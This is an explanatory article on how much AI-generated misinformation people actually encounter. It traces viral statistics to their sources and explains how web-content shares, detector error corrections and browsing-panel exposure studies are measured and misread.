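# How Much AI-Generated Misinformation People Actually See, and How to Measure It

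## The claim about AI and misinformation, and how to state it as a number

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request. They reached the general public in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and since then officials, journalists and some AI researchers have warned that easily produced AI falsehoods will overwhelm public information. Some social scientists think these warnings go beyond the evidence. They point to studies that recorded what people visited and viewed online, most of which found that false content made up a small part of the total and that a few people saw most of it. Both sides quote percentages, but these often describe different things, which is a large part of why the argument has lasted.

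Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Official documents often pair it with "disinformation", which is deliberate. AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video made wholly or largely by a generative model. Researchers differ on whether to count AI-edited content, such as a photograph retouched with an AI tool. Misinformation and AI-generated content overlap only in part, since a company's AI-made training video may contain nothing false, and a real photograph with a false caption can mislead without any use of AI.

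### Where the large numbers come from

The best-known number is 90%, usually attributed to Europol, the European Union's police agency. It comes from *Facing reality* (2022), a report on deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings or images of people saying or doing things they never did. The report cites unnamed experts who thought AI might be producing up to 90% of online content by 2026. It gives no measurement of how much content was synthetic in 2022 and no calculation of growth. The 90% is also a forecast of all synthetic media, not of misinformation. The report defines synthetic media as anything AI generated or manipulated, and says most of it serves gaming, better services or quality of life.

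Europol's footnote leads to a single book, Nina Schick's *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* (2020). A writer for the US magazine Reason saw the figure in The New York Times and, in *That Time We Tried To Make Sense of a Statistic*, traced it to Victor Riparbelli, whom Schick had interviewed. Riparbelli was chief executive of Synthesia, a London start-up that sells AI-generated video to large companies. He thought synthetic video might make up as much as 90% of video content within three to five years, or by about 2023 to 2025. Europol's version attributes the estimate to "experts", applies it to "online content" rather than video, and gives the date as 2026. Schick's own forecast was vaguer and included content only partly made by AI. When Schaefer (2021) interviewed her for *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, she expected it to become increasingly evident within five to seven years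 that all the content people engage with is wholly or partially AI-generated.

People still cite the number. In September 2026 an article from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), credited Europol with a forecast of 92% and presented as reassuring a newer figure of 52%, which comes from a sample of English-language news articles. Another team classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, according to FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). Both results are far below 90%, but neither strictly refutes the Europol claim, because nobody has defined a unit of "online content". A web page, a ten-second clip and a two-word comment might each count as one.

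A larger figure appeared in July 2023, when the US news outlet Axios reported in *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* that "by some estimates" AI-generated content could soon make up "99% or more of all information on the internet". Axios did not say whose estimates these were. Judging only by the matching numbers, the most likely origin is *What If 99% of the Metaverse Is Made by AI?* (Hvitved, 2022), where Sofie Hvitved of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies quoted her colleague Timothy Shoup. Shoup imagined a scenario in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, "gets loose", and said that in that case he would bet on 99% to 99.9% of the internet being AI-generated by 2025 to 2030. Hvitved wrote in the same passage that forecasting a particular percentage would be futile.

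The Axios piece also contains a better argument than its headline number. Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor who studies online rumours, told the reporters that generative models write text that is plausible but not reliably accurate, that they make it very cheap to run a disinformation campaign with messages for narrow audiences, and that manipulators may plant false material where the models will learn from it. These are reasons to expect more false content, but they are not evidence of how much of it anyone will see.

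The other main body of evidence is expert rankings. The best known appeared in the World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), which ranked misinformation and disinformation first among risks for the following two years. The Forum linked the danger to generative AI and to a period in which almost three billion people were due to vote. The ranking drew on 1,490 experts, according to *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-Term Risks*, from the Canadian research institute IISD. Misinformation led the two-year ranking again in 2025, when the Forum drew on just over 900 people, according to IISD's *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon*.

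The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) bases its ranking on a survey. Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, 1,105 people rated the likely severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and the Forum's staff took a simple average of the scores. Of the wider sample, 38% worked in business and 24% in academia. Misinformation ranked second over two years, behind "geoeconomic confrontation" (sanctions, tariffs and the like), and fourth over ten. In a separate question about which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 7% chose misinformation, which put it fifth. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was listed as a separate risk and ranked thirtieth over two years.

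The Forum did not ask these respondents how much misinformation exists, how many people see it, or what share of it AI makes. Its managing director writes in the preface that the report does not offer predictions. The answers also change with the question. In a companion survey, the Forum asked over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to pick the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. Misinformation ranked third in Canada and Armenia, but it was not in the top five in Australia, Belgium and Brazil, where economic downturn ranked first or close to it.

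Rankings change when people repeat them, much as the 90% figure did. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) write in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* that the experts of 2024 thought AI-powered misinformation was the biggest short-term risk. Those experts had rated misinformation and disinformation of every kind, and the Forum brought up AI in its commentary.

The same article is the best evidence on what the American public feared before the 2024 presidential election. In its August 2023 survey of 1,000 US adults, conducted by the firm Dynata, 83.4% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could spread misinformation in the campaign. Past use of ChatGPT or a similar tool had no detectable association with concern. The odds of concern were about 28% higher for each step up a seven-point scale of how often people encountered news about AI, and 47% higher among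 people who relied on television for AI news. The television link was strongest among people over 65, and a one-off survey cannot separate the effect of the medium from that of its viewers' age. The 83.4% is hard to interpret as a measure of what people had encountered, because the vote was more than a year away.

Later surveys are similar. *Deepfakes* (2026), a release from the German internet industry association eco, reports a YouGov poll in which 55% of German adults thought AI manipulation was likely to deceive them within five years. The question covered fraud and information theft as well as politics. There are real cases behind this fear. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to stay away from the primary. Phone calls do not appear in records of web visits or social media feeds, so the studies that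 sceptics rely on can miss such incidents.

### The case that the fears are overblown

In an influential early reply, *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) sorted the warnings into claims about quantity, quality and personalisation and answered each one.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. More supply would raise consumption only if false stories were scarce, or if many people wanted them and could not find them. They think neither is true, because false stories are already plentiful and most go unnoticed. False stories are also free, while good journalism is often paywalled. People who consume a lot of misinformation differ from everyone else in their motives, such as strong partisanship or low trust in institutions. Attention is also limited, so another million false articles would compete for the same hours of reading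 time.

The weak point is the assumption that people choose what they see. That describes website visits fairly well, but social media feeds show people things they did not ask for, so a flood of cheap content might increase exposure there without any rise in demand. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review in *Nature* by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, interprets the research on recommendation algorithms as supporting the demand explanation even for feeds, since the algorithms studied mostly offered extreme content to people who had already sought it out. Those studies predate mass-produced AI video.

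In response to the worry that AI will improve the quality of misinformation, Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that Photoshop has long let anyone make a false image look real, and that producers of misinformation often don't bother. A polished look may even work against them when they want to seem raw and authentic. If most people rarely see misinformation, they will rarely see better-made misinformation either. Reliable outlets can also use the same tools to improve their own work.

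They take a number for that last point from earlier work by Altay and Mercier with Alberto Acerbi. Misinformation's gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times that of reliable content before AI added more views to misinformation than to reliable content. Suppose people view 20 reliable items for every misleading one. If AI doubles the appeal of the misleading item, it adds one view, and if it makes the reliable items 5% more appealing, it also adds one view. The added views are therefore equal when misinformation's gain in appeal is 20 times as large, and at a ratio of 100 to 1 the factor is 100. But this compares only the totals. In the example, people now see twice as many misleading items, and anyone who thinks each one does damage won't be much reassured by an extra reliable article.

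They also discuss the "liar's dividend", in which better fakes let a politician dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made. They acknowledge limited evidence for it but argue that the tactic is older than generative AI and depends mostly on how much people already trust the speaker. Counts of exposure to fakes will miss this effect, whatever its size, because people can disbelieve a genuine recording without ever having seen a fake.

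Simon, Altay and Mercier's case has held up worst on personalisation. They argued that campaigns are limited by the cost of reaching people rather than the cost of writing to them, and that AI does little to lower the former. This argument still has force. They also held that language models lacked the information about individuals needed for tailoring, and that tailored political messages had small effects at best. By early 2025, Yan and colleagues had listed several experiments in which personalised or targeted messages from newer models were highly persuasive, sometimes more so than messages people had written, though other experiments found that personalisation itself added little. Simon, Altay and Mercier also set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots would build relationships with people and then mislead them.

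They largely set aside a fourth worry, that models misinform well-meaning users by accident, and saw no clear route by which such mistakes would spread widely. But a chatbot's wrong answer can misinform the person who asked without spreading any further. They also acknowledged that nearly all their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media. None of that evidence measured AI-generated content, which was too new in 2023, so they inferred its likely effect from how people had behaved before.

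### From what exists to what people do

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing five quantities: supply, exposure, attention, belief and behavior. Suppose someone uploads a fake video of a candidate withdrawing from a race. The video adds to the supply, which is how much of a kind of content exists, whether or not anyone sees it. Exposure covers content shown to a person and pages the person visited, so it includes the video once it appears on someone's screen. That person may scroll past without paying attention, or watch to the end and think it is a joke. Someone who believes it may never have intended to vote for that candidate, in which case it doesn't change their behavior.

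A large value at one stage does not guarantee a large value at the next. Europol's 90% and the 99% in Axios are both about supply, while the Forum's respondents were judging consequences and stated no view on the earlier stages. The Russian campaign around the 2016 US election shows how much the stages can differ. Russian accounts published many posts, which reached a great many Americans, yet Budak and colleagues cite Twitter research that found no association between exposure to them and changes in voters' attitudes or behaviour. Whether that finding generalises is part of an ongoing dispute about harm.

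Engagement means public reactions such as likes, shares and replies, and it belongs to none of the five stages. People read much that they never react to. Researchers and journalists still rely on engagement counts because platforms publish them but seldom publish exposure data.

### Four ways to overstate exposure

Budak and colleagues reviewed figures that circulate in public debate and found four recurring mistakes about exposure. Each involves a neglected denominator (the total used to calculate a share) or a poor proxy for what people saw.

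The most common mistake is to quote a count of views without the platform's total. In 2020 The New York Times reported that a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden had drawn more than 17 million views across social media. In the first quarter of 2023, the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the United States together drew 776.3 million views, which was 0.04% of all content views there, so the total was close to two trillion. If all 17 million views of the Biden video had been on Facebook in that quarter, they would have made up less than 0.001% of the total.

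In the most famous case, Facebook reported that content from the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg organisation behind the Russian fake accounts, had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. The same content made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in the Facebook news feed, or one item in 25,000. Both numbers can be true because "reached" includes anyone who scrolled past a single post.

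This correction can go too far, because a small share of views doesn't make a post unimportant. Even the 20 most popular posts in the country come to only 0.04% of views on Facebook. Most of a feed is family news and entertainment, so misinformation's share of the whole feed is a poor guide to how much of someone's political information is false. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute figures are huge, but argue that the effects are still likely to be small.

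Their next complaint is that commentators report how much misinformation individuals see without saying how much news they see altogether. Researchers often use a domain list, a list of websites that fact-checkers or other raters have judged untrustworthy, and count visits to those sites without reading each page. Around the 2016 election, sites on one such list accounted for 5.9% of Americans' visits to news websites. Another team counted television in the total and found that fake news sites made up 0.1% of the American media diet. The lists and methods differed too, but much of the gap between those figures comes from the choice of total. A prevalence, meaning the share that is misinformation or AI-generated, is therefore hard to interpret unless the total is stated. Americans themselves guess that a much higher share, 65%, of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

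Even with the right denominator, an average can mislead when exposure is concentrated, meaning that a small share of people receive most of it. In the Twitter data on Russian accounts, 1% of users received 70% of the exposures and 10% received 98%. If 1,000 users had 10,000 exposures distributed this way, the average would be 10 each, but the top 10 users would average 700 and the bottom 900 would average about 0.2.

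Finally, people use engagement as a measure of exposure. In a US study of Facebook, 7.0% of clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times went to fake news websites, compared with 2.5% in data representative of all clicks. A researcher who used only the widely shared links would have overstated the share nearly threefold.

Budak and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the studies they rely on. Domain lists overcount misinformation because untrustworthy sites also publish true articles, and undercount it because they miss unrated sites and false articles on respectable ones. Researchers rarely have data from inside mobile apps. They also have little data from outside the United States and Western Europe, and the harm may be worse in those places. Most of the exposure figures date from 2016 to 2021, before anyone could generate a convincing video from a text prompt. The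 figures are strong evidence that alarming numbers about exposure are often wrong. They provide a baseline for comparison, but they don't estimate exposure to AI-generated misinformation in 2026.

### Turning the 90% claim into a testable share

This kind of claim can be tested once it has a numerator, a denominator, a population and a period. "As much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026" has only the period, and the words "as much as" and "may" make it compatible with any percentage. The table gives three ways to complete the claim, the last of which is closest to what people usually fear when they repeat it.

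| | Supply | Exposure to AI content | Exposure to AI misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | New web pages that a model wrote wholly or largely | Views of AI-generated posts | Views of election posts that are AI-generated and also false or misleading |
| Denominator | All new web pages | All views of posts | All views of posts about the election |
| Population | English-language websites (no readers involved) | US adults on one named platform | US adults on the same platform |
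| Period | June 2026 | 1 September to 3 November 2026 | 1 September to 3 November 2026 |

The last share splits into two factors that researchers can measure separately:

share of views that go to AI misinformation = (share of views that go to misinformation) × (share of those misinformation views that go to AI-generated posts).

With invented values of 5% and 10%, the result is 0.5%, or one view in 200. The share of posts that are synthetic doesn't determine this result. It could be 0.5% on a platform where 90% of posts were synthetic, if most of them were harmless or had no audience, and also on one where only 2% were.

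Measuring views requires trace data, which are automatic records of what people did online rather than what they remember in a survey. One source is a browsing panel, a recruited sample of people who let software log the web addresses they visit. For posts inside a platform, a better tool is a view-weighted sample, a random sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views. A post with a million views is a thousand times as likely to be sampled as a post with a thousand views, so if 12 of 1,000 sampled posts are false, about 1.2% of views went to false posts.

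Researchers then have to judge each item twice, once for truth and once for origin. To judge truth, they use domain lists, professional fact-checkers, or Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections that appear under misleading posts. To judge origin, they use human investigators or an AI detector, software that estimates whether a generative model made the content. Errors distort the estimate most when the share being measured is small. If 5 posts in a sample of 1,000 are AI-generated and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 10 human-made posts, and the estimate will be up to three times the actual number.

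## Counting AI-written pages on the web

The supply of AI-written pages is easier to measure than people's exposure to them, because anyone can download a large archive of the public web. Four teams published estimates of the web's AI-written share in 2026, ranging from 10% to about 50%. The estimates differ mostly because the teams counted different pages, and partly because the software that identifies AI text makes errors.

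The full procedure is to sample pages from an archive, extract the text from each page's code, run an AI detector on it, correct for the detector's errors, and weight the sample to represent the whole archive. The usual source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has saved copies of public web pages since 2008 and now takes a new snapshot about once a month. Its crawler can't reach pages behind logins or inside apps, so these estimates leave out most social media posts. A text detector also can't count AI video on platforms.

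The simplest example is Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, which Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) published in August. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted pages that scored 0.2 or more. This included pages that AI had substantially edited as well as pages it wrote. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages met the threshold. Because a simple random sample already represents the archive, the team didn't need to weight the results. They reported the flagged share without correcting for the detector's errors.

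### Correcting for detector errors

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that it flags, so low sensitivity means many missed pages. Its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone, and 1 minus the specificity is the false-positive rate. The share of pages it flags is therefore a mixture of correct flags and false ones:

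flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If it flags 10% of all pages, the true share of AI-written pages is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 11.4%. Among 10,000 pages, 1,139 would be AI-written. The detector would catch 911 of these, miss 228, and wrongly flag 89 human-written pages. About one flag in eleven would be false, but the true share is higher than the flagged share because the misses outnumber the false alarms.

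If the same detector flags only 2% of pages, the true share is 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%. Among 10,000 pages, 127 are AI-written and the detector catches 101 of them, but it also flags 99 human pages, so about half of its flags are false. If it flagged 1.5% of pages, two-thirds of the flags would be false, and at 1%, all of them would be.

A small error in the detector's assumed false-positive rate also distorts a low estimate much more than a higher one. If the rate were actually 2%, the first estimate would fall only from 11.4% to 10.3%, while the second would fall to zero.

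The false-positive rate of AI-text detectors can be much higher on ordinary web pages than on the tidy texts used for testing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured it by running detectors on 30 Common Crawl snapshots from before January 2022. Language models had written very little of the web by then, so they treated nearly every flag as an error. They had set one detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of the human texts in a test collection as AI-written. On the old snapshots, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To check that these flags were errors, they ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged none of the 1,593 pages that Open Pangram had flagged. The false flags cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger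 the detector.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be AI-written, so Visokay and colleagues used collections of text that researchers had generated for testing. Open Pangram caught 72% of the AI texts in one large English collection, mostly from models of about 2023, but only 36% in a collection covering eight other languages. At 36%, each correct flag represents almost three AI pages, so estimates for non-English pages depend heavily on the correction for missed pages.

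The team fitted a statistical model that estimates the error rates and the AI share together, instead of putting fixed error rates into the formula. The model lets the false-positive rate vary with language, page length, type of web address and how well connected a site is. They then weighted the results, because they had deliberately sampled many more pages from well-connected sites than a random draw would include. For example, suppose 10% of pages on well-connected sites and 28% on less connected sites are AI-written. A sample with equal numbers of each gives 19%, but if less connected sites hold 90% of all pages, the correct figure is about 26%.

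Visokay and colleagues used 5.1 million web pages dating from 2019 to 2026 to estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

### Why the estimates range from 10% to 50%

The other two teams looked only at new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine stores old copies of web pages. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled addresses that the archive had saved for the first time, at most one per site. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words and ran that paragraph through a commercial Pangram detector. The 35% figure that FlowingData reported comes from this study.

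In May 2026, Graphite, a marketing firm that advises companies on search traffic, published *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Its researchers took 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl, each with at least 100 words, a publication date and a hidden label that tells search engines the page is an article. They averaged the results of three AI detectors and classed 49.9% of the articles from the first quarter of 2026 as primarily AI-generated.

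| Source | AI share | Whole | What counts as AI | Corrected for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 10% | English pages in the July 2026 snapshot | AI-written or substantially AI-edited | No |
| Pew Research Center | 35% | The subset of those pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | Same | No |
| Visokay and colleagues | about 24% | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | AI-written or AI-edited | Yes |
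| Dolezal and colleagues | 35% | New English sites, one page each, mid-2025 | AI-written or AI-assisted | No |
| Graphite | 50% | New English articles, early 2026 | More than half of the text, in most cases | No, but tested error rates averaged under 2% |

The first and third rows are the hardest to reconcile, because the two teams used Common Crawl snapshots taken a month apart and relied mainly on the same detector. The gap is also larger than the table shows, because Pew sampled only English pages. For English pages alone, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure.

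Most of that gap comes from the denominator. Visokay and colleagues dropped every page from which their software could not extract at least 500 characters (about 80 English words) of main text. This removed 42% of the archive, including navigation menus and login screens, which have little text. If none of the dropped pages contained AI text, including them would lower the English figure from 32.8% to roughly 19%.

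The teams also gave the detector different text. Pew Research Center used all the body text on a page, which usually includes menus and cookie notices, while Visokay and colleagues tried to isolate the main text first. Human-written boilerplate around an AI-written article can bring the page's score below the threshold. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without text extraction, and with all English pages in the denominator, their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of pages. Pew's 10% is below that range, although Visokay and colleagues write that the range "brackets" it.

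The remaining difference may come from the threshold. Pew's setting flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% for the other team's, and a stricter setting misses more AI text. Even if Pew's detector caught only 72% of AI pages, the correction formula would raise its estimate only from 10% to just under 13%.

Both denominators are valid, but pages that contain actual writing are the more useful one for studying public information. The 24% figure is less certain than its published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% implies. No set of web pages from after 2022 is known to be human-written, so a rise in flagged pages could mean more AI text or more false positives. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detector's error rates changed once and then stayed constant. In a small pilot that let the rates change gradually, the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on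 how much change the model allowed.

The team included a second detector, Binoculars, partly to separate these explanations, but it did little better than chance on real web pages. Among pages in recent snapshots that both detectors scored, Binoculars also flagged only 8% to 13% of those Open Pangram flagged, so in practice the estimate depends on Open Pangram alone.

Much of the archive predates ChatGPT, which lowers Pew's overall share. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship in July 2026. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew notes that they are not a random subset. Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%, but their figure is not closely comparable because their data end more than a year earlier and they counted each site only once, whatever its size.

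Graphite's higher figure fits its narrower sample. Companies often publish articles to attract search traffic, and AI makes this much cheaper, so pages labelled as articles for search engines probably contain the most AI text. The figure doesn't cover shop listings, local business pages or forums. Detector error is unlikely to have produced it, because when 50% of pages are flagged, error rates of 2% in each direction cancel out exactly in the formula.

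Graphite also found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of the whole archive grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. A steady share of new articles can still raise the share of the whole archive. Suppose an archive has 1,000 pages, 100 of them AI-written, and gains 200 pages a year, half of them AI-written. Its AI share rises from 10% to about 17% after one year and 21% after two. But growth slows in this example, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up. Either the archive is replacing old pages faster, or AI use is still rising on the kinds of pages that Graphite left out.

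Another source of disagreement is where to draw the line between human and AI writing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) pointed out that a person may use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit an article, and that a single percentage hides these differences. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 353 essays and scientific texts with a known amount of AI writing. Pangram's detectors flagged a quarter or more of the documents in which AI had written less than a quarter of the text. Another detector, Binoculars, flagged fewer than half of the documents in which AI had written more than three-quarters.

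All four teams used a Pangram detector, so a weakness in Pangram's products could affect every estimate. Only Graphite averaged Pangram's results with those of two other companies' detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks. All three showed a similar trend, which is the best available evidence that the growth is not an artefact of one company's software.

### AI-written text and false text

Detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text, but they don't measure whether it is true, and there is little direct evidence on accuracy. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as its AI share rose. They used an OpenAI model to extract up to five factual claims from each page in a sample, and paid 50 people to check the claims against reliable sources. They then compared the proportion of refuted claims each month with the AI share of new sites. The correlation was not statistically significant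 (−0.19, p = 0.27), and its direction was towards fewer refuted claims as the AI share rose. In their survey of US adults, most respondents thought they were encountering more false information as AI content spread.

This test could easily have missed a real effect. The 50 checkers assessed five articles each, so the test covered at most 250 articles over about 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. With 33 data points, a correlation must reach about 0.34 in either direction to be significant. The test also compared months with each other, not AI pages with human ones, so it provides little evidence about whether an AI-written page is more likely to contain errors.

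In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a Pangram detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% in total. The researchers then read 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, and found at least one made-up or incorrect claim in 41% of the AI group and 5% of the human group. Typical errors included invented quotations and wrong statistics and dates.

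The difference is large, but AI may not have caused all of it. AI use was much more common at smaller papers, and a paper with few staff might both use more AI and check its articles less. The sample is also small, and many of these errors are much less serious than a fabricated political scandal, though they still count as misinformation.

Leaving aside the mixed articles, humans wrote an estimated two-thirds of the newspaper articles with a false claim, even though AI-generated articles were eight times as likely to contain one. About 5.2% of articles were AI-generated, and 41% of those had a false claim, which makes 2.1% of all articles. About 91% were human-written, and 5% of those had a false claim, which makes 4.5% of all articles. With only 100 human-written articles checked, their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which would put the human share of articles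 with a false claim between about half and more than four-fifths.

The low-prevalence problem also affects the newspaper data. Among papers with a circulation above 100,000, the detector flagged only 1.7% of articles, so a false-positive rate of 1% would make more than half of those flags wrong. But the detector seems far more accurate on newspaper text than Open Pangram is on general web pages. Russell and colleagues ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, most of the flags are correct. At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in summer 2025 but only 0.7% of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces came from guest contributors, including senators and company executives. Readers rarely know about the AI use, since only seven of 200 flagged articles sampled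 from different newspapers disclosed it.

Other researchers have counted whole websites that rely on AI to produce content. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 1,121 by 11 November 2024, according to *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024). NewsGuard counts a site if there is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content and strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. The site's layout must also lead an average reader to assume that human journalists wrote the content, and the site must not clearly disclose its use of AI. NewsGuard's analysts look for evidence such as chatbot error messages left in articles. This method finds careless operators more easily than careful ones, so the true number was probably higher.

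The count is still a poor guide to misinformation. None of the four criteria requires a site to have published anything false, and many of these sites rewrite other outlets' stories to earn advertising money. Some do spread falsehoods, and O'Connor describes an AI-generated site with Iranian backing that promoted an unverified story about the suicide of a supposed psychiatrist of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. But the figure of 1,121 comes without a total to compare it with, and it includes a site with ten readers on the same terms as one with a million. O'Connor also makes the more alarming statement that a website claiming to cover local news is more likely than not to be fake, but this too describes sites rather than what people read.

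### Which AI pages are easy to find

How well linked a site is may give a rough idea of how many readers its AI pages get. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the most central tier contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the least central. The central tier includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, while the outer tiers are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two outermost tiers held about 70% of pages and accounted for 79% of the increase in AI text since December 2021.

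PageRank can also serve as a rough stand-in for attention, since it approximates how often someone who clicked links at random would land on each site. Weighting the tiers by their share of PageRank, instead of their number of pages, would lower the overall AI share from 24% to between 16% and 21%. (This is a range because Visokay and colleagues give no exact August figures in their text for the third, fourth and fifth tiers, counting from the centre.) But real people don't click at random, and a site such as WordPress.org ranks highly because millions of other sites link to it.

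Search results are closer to what people see than counts of all web pages. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. It classed 14% of the articles as AI-generated, but only 7% of those ranked first. The share was 18% among articles cited in answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service. In a separate Graphite analysis, *AI Content & Search*, pages written entirely by AI made up about 3% of search results, and pages that were more than half AI about 12%.

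These figures are probably too high. The detector used for the June 2025 results wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles in Graphite's own tests and missed 0.6% of AI-written ones. Correcting for both error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers the 14% to about 10%, and the 7% in first position to about 3%.

Graphite compares the AI-written share of search results with the AI-written share of new articles, which is half, and suggests that AI articles don't perform well in search. The comparison exaggerates the difference because search results include articles from before ChatGPT, which AI is very unlikely to have written. In a fairer test, Graphite took search terms that returned both kinds of article, picked one of each at random, and found that the human-written one tended to rank higher. The site could still matter more than the writing, since AI text is concentrated on sites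 with few links and search engines use links to rank pages. All of this evidence comes from one marketing firm and covers what Google showed people in mid-2025, not what they clicked on or how many reached AI-written pages through social media or advertising.

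## Recording which websites people visit

A browsing panel records which pages people open, not just which ones Google shows them. Researchers compare the panel's logs with a list of untrustworthy domains to see how many of those pages were on untrustworthy sites. Much of the evidence that exposure to misinformation is low comes from these panels.

Three studies used the polling firm YouGov's panel around the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. The share of adults who visited at least one untrustworthy site fell from 44% in 2016 to 26% in 2020 and about 16% in 2024. The 2024 study also looked for visits to AI-generated sites and found few.

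### From a volunteer's browser to a national estimate

*Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) established the approach that later studies followed. The study used members of YouGov's Pulse panel, who had agreed to install tracking software in return for rewards and could switch it off or remove it at any time. Of the 3,251 people who answered the survey in October 2016, 2,525 also had page-by-page records from a laptop or desktop computer.

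People who accept tracking may differ from people who don't, so the researchers compared the panel with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey that interviews people face to face. The two samples were similar on most demographic traits, but the panel had too few people without a high school education. It also leaned Democratic, with 42% of its members intending to vote for Hillary Clinton and 33% for Donald Trump. This lowers the estimate of visits to untrustworthy sites, because Trump supporters visited them more often than Clinton supporters. The panel also had more Facebook users. In the panel, 76% visited Facebook more than ten times during the study, while 62% of the face-to-face sample had an account and had used it in the past month. This raises the estimate, because heavy Facebook users also visited untrustworthy sites more often.

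The software recorded the time and address of each page a member opened in any browser on the computer, except for passwords and financial transactions. Privacy protection can limit the detail. In the 2020 study, most of the addresses YouGov captured contained only the name of the site, so the researchers could see that someone had opened obamawatcher.com but not which article.

Longer recordings increase the most quoted result, reach, which is the share of people who visited a listed site at least once. Someone with a 1% chance of opening such a site on any given day has a 32% chance of doing so in 39 days, the length of the 2016 and 2020 recordings, and a 97% chance in a year. The share of visits that go to such sites doesn't grow with time if habits stay the same, so it is easier to compare between studies.

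Computing that share requires deciding what counts as news. Guess and colleagues started with sites that another team's software had classified as focusing on national news, politics or world affairs, and removed Amazon, Twitter and YouTube, which the software had also included. They added visits to untrustworthy sites, calculated each person's share and averaged the shares, which gave 5.9%. This average counts light and heavy readers equally. If one person opens 98 news pages, none of them on an untrustworthy site, and another opens two, one of them on an untrustworthy site, the average of their shares is 25%, although only 1% of the pages came from an untrustworthy site.

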